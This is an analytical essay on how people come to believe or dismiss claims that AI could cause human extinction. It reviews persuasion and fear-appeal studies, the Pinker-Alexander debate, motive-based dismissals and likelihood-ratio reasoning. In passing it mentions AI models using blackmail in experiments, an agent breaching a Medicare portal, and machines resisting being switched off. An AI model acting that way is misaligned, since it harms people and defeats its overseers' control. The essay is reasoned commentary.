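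These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, although the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the comparison. If those who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to complete a second survey, the average change across the whole audience was smaller than the one measured.

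The event also had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of Soares' arguments from the effect of sitting for an hour among worried people, or of guessing which answer the organisers hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. Attendees answered immediately after the event, so the survey didn't measure what they believed a month later. In a stronger design, the organisers would admit a random half of ticket applicants and survey both halves some weeks later. Having someone other than the speaker analyse the results would also help.

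### Wording and content

Writers often describe AI as if it were a person, and critics worry that this misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording matters by giving 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each text came in two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

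The wording made almost no difference to what people thought about losing control of AI, the effectiveness of safety testing, AI's effect on society or several other topics. This is a little surprising, because people in the robot experiments reacted strongly to a humanlike appearance. Perhaps a verb is too weak a cue compared with a face. People also read such verbs about AI all the time, so one more article may add little. The researchers point out that years of exposure could still have an effect.

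Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Hinton's departure from Google, and a report of experiments in which AI models used blackmail. Afterwards, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

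The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there was a change as if there was none. The factor was over 147,000 for AI's effect on society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and about 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive for loss of control, the topic closest to extinction. The packet clearly made people think worse of AI, but did not clearly convince them that humans might lose control of it.

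Even the result on safety testing is less secure than the figure of 37 makes it seem. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the Doomsday readers with readers of the neutral packets, but they only compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after the reading.

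### The case against talking about extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI might cause human extinction but advise campaigners not to lead with it. Their concern is *mobilisation*, which means getting people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to achieve this, and they give three psychological reasons:

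- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to *terror management theory*, such reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves ever faster feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a takeover by machines.

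Something that doubles every four months becomes 8 times as large in a year and 512 times as large in three years. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line will expect it to be only 22 times as large after three years. This mistake could make people complacent about how soon dangerous machines will arrive, but it weakens only those warnings that depend on speed. A campaigner can still argue that machines with aims different from ours would be dangerous, without saying when anyone will build them.

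Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants completed 15 rounds, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth.

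This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one compelling. But it only ranks the messages against each other, so the one that comes last might still persuade many people to sign a petition. Participants also judged for themselves what would move them, and nobody observed whether it did.

The ranking fits the argument about personal experience better than the argument about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people that they could die, but these messages did better than those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They attribute its success to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people can face a great deal of death in a message as long as they can picture it. Carlsmith similarly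 found it hard to feel afraid of AI when he could only imagine tiny robots.

The other experiments also give reason to doubt that people simply shut out warnings of extinction. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people take catastrophic risks more seriously, and the Harvard audience became more worried. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a story about harm from AI, and every version increased their concern. But none of these studies tracked whether people signed petitions or wrote to politicians. They show that warnings can change what people say they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues could accept that and still doubt that anyone will act.

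Opinion polls leave the same gap. Polls from 2025 and earlier, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, found about 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 found 73% concerned about human survival, but it asked a different question soon after Coxon's resignation, so we can't conclude that concern rose by 13 points. Still, 73% is hard to reconcile with the idea that much of the population can't engage with the subject. But people can be concerned about AI without making it a priority or acting on it. When Trippenbach's own organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. To test the claim about mobilisation in late 2026, pollsters would have to repeat that ranking and ask people what they have done about AI.

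When campaigners follow the advice to talk about jobs and children, a voter who wants to protect jobs may be satisfied with a retraining scheme, and a parent with age limits on chatbots. Neither policy would stop a company from building a machine that could kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for regulation that also reduces the larger risks, but their experiment doesn't test whether support for one kind of rule leads to support for the other.

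### When fear leads to action and when to denial

Health campaigners have used fear for much longer than people who warn about AI have. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to frighten people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total, from experiments on subjects such as smoking, vaccination and safe driving. On average, people who received the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions or behaviour in line with the advice, a small to moderate effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

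On average, the effect was stronger when a message included an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. In one of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a frightening message had no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). But in another study, the frightening message worked very well without an efficacy statement.

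The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious enough, they then judge whether they can do anything about it. A driver who reads that texting at the wheel kills people will probably put her phone in the glove compartment if she thinks she can easily do so. If she thinks she can't give up texting, she may instead deal with her fear by deciding that she is good enough to text and drive safely, which reduces her fear but not the danger.

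According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious audiences may stop paying attention, turn against the person warning them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. Some reactions to warnings about AI look like these defences, but a person can also reject a warning because she has found a mistake in it, so disagreement alone is not enough to show that she is in denial.

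Denial seems to be less common than the model might suggest. If frightening people without telling them what to do made them defensive, messages without efficacy statements should backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages are less effective on average but do not backfire, and could not identify any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They also tested three predictions that terror management theory makes about messages that mention death, as 89 of the 248 did, and found support for none. This is also a problem for the first of Trippenbach and colleagues' reasons, although a message about one's own lung cancer may work differently from one about human extinction.

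*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute about fear appeals, in which opponents argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Much of the evidence also concerns what people say they intend to do. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, only one study measured behaviour. That study found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

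Extinction by AI is a difficult subject for a fear appeal because an individual can do so little about it. A smoker can protect her lungs by quitting. Someone afraid of AI can easily sign a petition, but she may doubt that it will influence a company in another country. In psychologists' terms, her self-efficacy is high but her response-efficacy is low. She might then do nothing, or calm herself by deciding that the whole idea is science fiction, which would lower her p(doom) although she had learned nothing new about AI. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better when they recommend doing something once than when they recommend a lasting change of habits, and signing a petition takes only a minute.

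*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford, applying these ideas to AI. She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the articles.

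The fearful article made people rate the existential risk from AI highest. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, though the differences between the articles were not significant. People who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, but the hopeful article had the advantage that its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

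This agrees well with the research on health. Fear gives people a reason to want something done, and they are more willing to support a particular measure if they think it will help. But the study is only suggestive. Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. She wrote only one article for each tone and concedes that the articles certainly differ in other ways. To allow for this, she asked participants what they had felt while reading, but those who felt more afraid may already have been more worried about AI.

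### Persuasion and accuracy

These studies measured how much frightening messages changed people's views, but had no independent standard for what those views should have been. Their results may be enough for a campaigner who wants to know whether a message works. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is needs to know whether the message leaves people with better-justified beliefs, and none of the studies was designed to test that.

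Suppose a skilled speaker would persuade a third of any audience that AI will probably destroy humanity, whether or not the danger is real. If he persuaded a third of last night's audience, that would be no evidence about whether the danger is real. His arguments may be excellent, but we would have to examine them to find out.

Research on fear appeals gives some reason to worry that fear can persuade people without good arguments. A few of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected varied both the amount of fear and the quality of the arguments. In one, fear moved people's attitudes by 0.46 standard deviations when the arguments were weak and by 0.47 when they were strong. In another by the same researchers, fear moved people towards the message only when the arguments were strong. The samples had about 40 or 50 people each, which is too few to show which result is typical.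 Roniger's participants found the fearful article less credible than the others, but it raised their estimates of the risk the most.

The Harvard results have two possible explanations. Newcomers may have changed their minds more because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, while the experts already knew them. If so, we might expect the experts to have arrived with higher estimates, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly before the event. Or the newcomers may have been swayed by a strong case for alarm because they didn't yet know the best replies to it, which could explain why the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates afterwards. There were only ten self-described experts, and they had all chosen to attend, so the results don't firmly support either explanation.

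Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may be right, but people persuaded by a bad argument usually become more confident too.

Researchers could test for accuracy by asking the audience to forecast events in the near future, such as whether an AI model will pass a particular test by the end of the year. A common scoring method gives each forecast a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who moves from 50% to 70% reduces their penalty from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event happens, and increases it from 0.25 to 0.49 if it doesn't. If a talk improves people's understanding of AI, their average penalty over many questions should be lower than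 that of a similar group who didn't hear it. This would mostly test what people believe about machines' abilities and perhaps their aims. Researchers couldn't score forecasts of extinction this way, because nobody would be alive to record the result if extinction happened.

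## How each side explains the other by its emotions

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and many people responded by discussing him instead of the danger. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reports seeing false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus defended Coxon even though he thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction.

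People on both sides of the debate attribute their opponents' views to feelings or motives. Sceptics describe the alarmed as childish, devout or eager for investors' money, while the alarmed say sceptics are in denial or protecting their profits. Turing similarly suspected his critics of avoiding a thought they dreaded.

The habit is older than Coxon's thread. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures and a lot of angry criticism. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) took the reaction as a sign of a new "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing harms and people concerned about its possible future dangers. When people associate a belief with a rival group, they are tempted to ask what is wrong with the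 group instead of whether the belief is true.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest exchange of the autumn was between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had doubted AI catastrophes in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira's programme notes for *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

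Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate. He called such debates a spectator sport and asked why they shouldn't bet on verifiable predictions rather than on who could persuade an audience. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever having called him names. But he stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

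Pinker is right about that, but he has sometimes done both in the same passage. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. This is an argument, because a conclusion that depends on many uncertain steps can be much less likely than any one of them, as the arithmetic near the start showed. It would be just as true coming from a friend of the worriers. Pinker also says that they share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Rationalists try to overcome biases in their own thinking, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, but belonging to either group doesn't make any of the worriers' assumptions more dubious.

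In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker objected to imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". It is unclear whether he was describing a mistake in the argument or explaining the fear as something that people project from their own species onto machines. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* replied that Pinker hadn't understood the other side, and another suggested that he might not have read about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once someone has unplugged it. The argument may be wrong, but it doesn't assume that the robot enjoys power, so explaining why people imagine power-hungry robots doesn't count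 against it.

Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own. He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable and admitted that he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage. But he promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honour afterwards, so the replies are fairly easy to separate from the attacks.

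In the first argument, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that we can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than this. He cites research in which one general factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on benchmarks as different as trivia and software engineering. He also mentions a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

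The cruise ship example is a good answer to anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. It is less useful against Pinker's point about experiments, since a very intelligent machine might still have to wait months for a laboratory result. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason for this to happen just before machines reach the human level. Even if he is right, this supports only the premise about ability, and his opponents can still dispute the premises about aims and power.

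Alexander also goes through Pinker's past doubts about language models, from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, for example, Marcus pointed out that the models of the time couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. These remarks are relevant to how far we should trust Pinker's next forecast, though they are about him rather than about machines. Pinker has not behaved like the defensive person described earlier, who names a new impossible task whenever a machine masters the old one. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

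In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a machine kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the year the authors considered most likely when they published, is only six weeks away. In the scenario, though, superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and the killing comes in mid-2030.

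In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins (2026) says that Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points". The phrase could mean that nobody has derived the numbers from a record of past cases, which is true, but equally true of a sceptic's 0.1%. It could also mean that the numbers reflect how frightened people are. This may be partly true, since Carlsmith admits that his own worry varies from day to day, but the sceptic's number would then reflect a mood too.

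Robbins says the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" but has little idea what they disagree about. She points out in her parody that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Their policies differ considerably, but less than their tone suggests.

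### Fantasy, religion and salesmanship

People who call fears of machine intelligence childish usually compare them to stories. Marx writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that a superintelligence turning on its creators sounds like the plot of a science fiction film, and Marcus writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Someone who believes in killer machines only because he saw them in films should believe in them less once he realises this. But novelists sometimes guess correctly. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and a physicist who dismissed the possibility in 1939 because it came from a novel would have been mistaken.

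The title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, instead compares fear of AI extinction to panic over Covid. Covid killed millions of people, so the danger was real even if the public panicked. Someone who calls a reaction a panic is saying it was excessive or badly directed, but still has to say how large the danger was.

Other critics describe belief in superintelligence as a religion. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, blames the AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god". Ball writes that people treated Stephen Hawking's "regular prophecies" about AI with the gravity due to a guru. The belief does resemble a religion, since both involve an all-powerful being, a last day and a small group who saw it coming. The comparison also fits the optimists, who expect the machine to abolish disease and perhaps death. However, an astronomer who discovered a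 large asteroid on course for the Earth would also announce a last day, and we would judge her claim by checking her calculations.

The comparison would be a stronger criticism if it concerned how believers treat evidence. When a date for the end of the world passes, some religious groups choose a new date and remain just as certain. If people worried about AI did the same after every failed forecast, there would be good reason to distrust their forecasts. Korman also makes a claim that doesn't depend on the comparison. An OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal, and he thinks the companies' preoccupation with a future god makes ordinary security failures like this one worse. One could investigate this by looking at how the companies spend their time and money.

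The most common charge is that the warnings are advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, explains how this could work. AI companies spend enormous sums on a product that doesn't yet pay for itself, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars. Investors will want the most powerful technology in history for that price, and if they hear that AI could end civilisation, they will assume it can also do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio thinks the warnings serve this purpose whether or not anyone intends them to, but he says the risks can also be real.

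That concession matters because Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If Serazio is right, Coxon could be sincere and still help to sell AI. But then the charge explains why the warning spreads and why companies tolerate it, but not why Coxon believed it. It also can't explain where the idea came from. Even Ball, who thinks the industry has imposed the story on everyone else, points out that Bostrom was giving such warnings in 2014, before there was any chatbot to sell.

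A commercial motive might lead a company either to exaggerate its product's power and attract investment, or to call for a slowdown and save money. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, some people take the developers' alarm as proof of danger, while others suspect that the calls to slow down come from a wish to spend less on a race that nobody can win. Because the commercial explanation fits both actions, it is too vague to test until its supporters say which companies would gain from which warnings, and when.

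Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book about prediction, explains forecasts about AI in several ways in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). She calls predictions "wishful" because what people desire affects what they expect. She suspects that doom is partly a marketing strategy for some forecasters, while others differ in their appetite for risk, their emotional intelligence or their sense of history. She thinks the forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, and a larger group that included many forecasters with excellent records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Part of the gap needs no psychological explanation, because the groups were forecasting different outcomes with deadlines a century apart, but the rest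 is still very large.

### Denial, interests and odd people

People who worry about AI have their own explanations of why others don't. The simplest is that people whose income depends on AI find it hard to believe that it is dangerous. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal applies this to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use. Singal thinks it would be extremely silly to treat Huang's advice not to panic as unbiased, because nobody has more reason to oppose a panic.

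People can thus cite money to explain away both alarm and calm. Véliz gives a more psychological version of this explanation, saying that technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them. She compares them with bankers before the 2008 crisis, who mostly gambled with other people's money. This may explain why executives take risks, but we can't judge from it how large the risks are, just as we can't judge a particular loan by whether the banker is greedy.

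The journalist Jesse Singal mainly criticises what he calls the "Weirdo Argument". Many people who worry about AI come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which Singal describes as heavily male, perhaps more often autistic than the general population, and including many people with unusual lifestyles, such as polyamory. He says none of this is a reason to discount their claims. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of these people, so that readers can allow for his bias. The executives on the other side have media training, and Huang wears a stylish leather jacket. A reader who judges by appearances will favour the executives without noticing that she hasn't compared any arguments.

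Singal's main example is a *New York Times* column by Cal Newport, a computer scientist. I think Singal is a little unfair to it. Newport argued that the apocalyptic tone of leading AI figures doesn't mean they have seen evidence the rest of us haven't, because rationalists always talk about AI this way. This would be a bad reply to an argument about what machines can do, but it is a reasonable one to someone who says the danger must be real because the insiders are frightened, as many people were saying in September 2026.

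In April 2026, the dispute about emotions became a dispute about violence, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Shapira, in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, says that the attacker had joined the online chat of PauseAI, a campaign group to which Shapira belongs, and had written about 30 messages there. According to Shapira, when the attacker hinted at taking matters into his own hands, other members told him that this was not what they did. Some critics nevertheless blamed Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shapira's guest, the investor Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Yudkowsky was proposing that states enforce a treaty, which is very different from encouraging individuals to attack people's homes, though an unstable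 reader might not care about the difference. If alarming language makes attacks more likely, that is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real, since a true warning could also provoke a violent person.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are a poor source of information about molecules, but other chemists independently confirmed that benzene does have a ring structure.

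In an essay from the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis called a particularly tempting form of the mistake *Bulverism*. He invented a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what led to the error.

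Lewis didn't deny that people have bad motives, but he thought that one has to show that a man is wrong before explaining why. He gave the example of someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. We might suspect wishful thinking, but to find out we have to do the sum ourselves rather than study his character. His wishes matter only if he made a mistake, which they may then explain.

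Much of the debate after Coxon's resignation fits this pattern. Someone who says that Alexander is afraid because he is male, or that Pinker is calm because the truth would upset him, has assumed the answer to the question in dispute. Such explanations also can't help us choose between views, because they work equally well against all of them. Nearly everyone in the debate has a sex, an income, some friends and a reputation that an opponent can point to.

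### When an explanation does undermine a belief

Some explanations of a belief give us a reason to abandon it. Suppose a man is sure that his neighbour steals his newspaper, then learns that a hypnotist gave him this belief during a stage act. The neighbour may still be a thief, but without other evidence the man no longer has any reason to think so.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a *debunking argument*. In a 2011 paper on evolutionary debunking, Guy Kahane set out its general form:

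1. Something other than the truth of the belief explains why the person holds it.
2. The process that produced the belief does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the same belief even if the belief had been false.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

I have slightly simplified the wording of the premises. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying it is false, so a debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy if its premises are true. But the premises are hard to establish. To debunk someone's fear of AI, a critic has to show not just that she is anxious, but that anxiety explains her belief, that she would have held it whatever the evidence was, and that she has no other good reason for it.

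Most attempts in this debate fail to meet the last condition. A woman may have become interested in AI because a film frightened her, then spent ten years reading about machine learning. The film explains why she became interested, but not why she accepts a particular argument today.

### How much someone's alarm is worth

The *likelihood ratio* makes this more precise. It compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. When the evidence is that an expert is alarmed,

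likelihood ratio = P(alarm | danger is real) / P(alarm | danger is not real)

Suppose a woman has examined the arguments about AI herself and arrived at a credence of 10% in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that an engineer at an AI company is alarmed. She thinks that there was a 60% chance of this if a catastrophe is really coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. To update, she multiplies her odds by the ratio:

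(1 to 9) × 3 = 3 to 9

Odds of 3 to 9 are a credence of 3/12, or 25%.

Next, she learns that the engineer has been terrified of every new technology since childhood and would have been alarmed in any case. The chance of his alarm is now the same whether or not the danger is real, so the ratio is 1, her odds return to 1 to 9, and her credence returns to 10%. The 10% remains because it came from arguments that she had checked, which don't depend on the engineer's childhood. Somebody who concludes that there is no danger because the people who warn of it are neurotic discards that 10% as well as the 15 points that their alarm added.

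The same calculation works for calm. Under the rule in Carlsmith's essay, if an engineer's alarm is evidence of danger, his calm must be evidence of safety. Using the woman's figures, the chance that the engineer would be calm is 40% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. This ratio of 0.5 would reduce her credence from 10% to about 5%. But if she learns that he owns many shares and would have been calm whatever he had seen, she should return to 10%.

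| What she knows about the engineer | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 10% |
| He is alarmed, and evidence affects him | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| He is alarmed, but would have been anyway | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| He is calm, and evidence affects him | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5% |
| He is calm, but would have been anyway | 40% | 40% | 1 | 10% |

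An investor's delight about AI's future is likewise evidence that it will go well only if he would have been less delighted had the prospects been worse. If he is delighted by every company he invests in, his delight is not evidence either way, and we can judge only the arguments he offers.

Even when someone has the motive we suspect, it seldom fully explains his reaction. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that the engineer would be alarmed whatever the facts and that he responds to evidence as she first assumed. The probability of his alarm is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, so her credence that the danger is real should be about 13%. A plausible suspicion about someone's motives should therefore usually lead us to give his testimony less weight, but not to ignore it.

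The psychological discovery would have to reveal something more to bring her estimate below 10%, such as that the engineer worries mainly when things are safe. More realistically, she might find that her 10% depended on him, perhaps because she had accepted a premise on his word and forgotten where she got it. She would then have to work out her estimate without that premise.

### When psychology matters

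The calculation suggests that a person's feelings and interests are worth discussing when he asks us to take his word for something, because how reliable his word is depends partly on his psychology. If he gives an argument that we can check, we should check it.

Outsiders have to rely a good deal on testimony when they judge AI companies, because they can't see the redacted evidence behind METR's conclusion about Anthropic or try unreleased models. Marcus thinks that Coxon, who had worked at the two companies for about three years, could testify to what many of his colleagues believed. But he thinks some of what Coxon wrote was speculation outside his expertise, which deserved only as much weight as the arguments he gave for it.

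The charge that warnings are marketing is relevant to testimony in the same way. If a company would warn of its product's terrifying power whether or not the product was dangerous, its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, and we should ignore them. An employee who resigns to make the same claim is less likely to be marketing the product, because he gives up his job. His resignation is some evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also give up their jobs for false beliefs.

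A researcher's alarm is also weaker evidence of danger if it began before he had access to any secrets. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI safety, and worried people presumably prefer to work there, so we would expect to find many frightened researchers at the company even if its secret models were harmless. This is the sound part of Newport's argument. A researcher who joined as a sceptic and became alarmed at work would tell us more than one who had been afraid for a decade, because what he saw there would be an obvious possible explanation for the change.

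Membership of a community can matter for a related reason. If three engineers became alarmed independently, and each one's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3, the woman should multiply her odds by 27, which brings them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if all three are alarmed because they read the same book, she has in effect learned only that the book persuades engineers, and something close to 25% is more reasonable. Pinker's aside about the shared membership of people who fear AI would be useful if he meant that we shouldn't count them as independent witnesses. We also shouldn't count calm executives as independent if they sit on each other's boards.

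Psychology also matters when a premise rests on an intuition that nobody has argued for. Some people find it obvious that a superintelligent machine would get around any safeguard, while others find the whole scenario obviously preposterous. If they offer no argument, the only thing left to examine is where the intuition comes from. When Hanson charges that people "other" machines, he is challenging an intuition of this kind, about whose survival matters.

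In an email discussion with Pinker (*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*), Hanania wondered whether arguments about the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, had primed people's intuition that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will rise past us. Someone who believes in the single scale only because he spent years arguing about IQ should be less sure of it. But Alexander also offers evidence for something like a general factor in people, animals and AI models, so anyone answering him has to dispute the studies or what he infers from them. Hanania's explanation could still be true of others who never looked for evidence.

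### Testing a psychological explanation

Most of these explanations are also untested. One exception concerns hope rather than fear. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at people who had publicly predicted that we would one day be able to copy our minds into computers. She noticed that the predicted dates tended to fall around when the forecasters would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later called this the *Maes-Garreau law*, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a technology they long for, such as the singularity, will arrive just in time to save them from death.

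Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machine intelligence. Where they could establish a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected date of death. If the law were true, the predictions would cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, so a 30-year-old would tend to predict AI in about 45 years and a 60-year-old in about 15. They found no such cluster.

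Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and people had been making such predictions for decades. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This was a good reason to distrust the dates, and it didn't depend on guesses about anyone's fear of death.

The test has limits. It used only published predictions, and someone who expects nothing to happen for 200 years is less likely to publish one. It also couldn't rule out that a wish to live for ever influenced some individuals. And it would be of little use for today's most dramatic forecasts, such as superintelligence within five years, because that date falls within the expected lifetime of almost everyone who might make the prediction, whatever they hope for.

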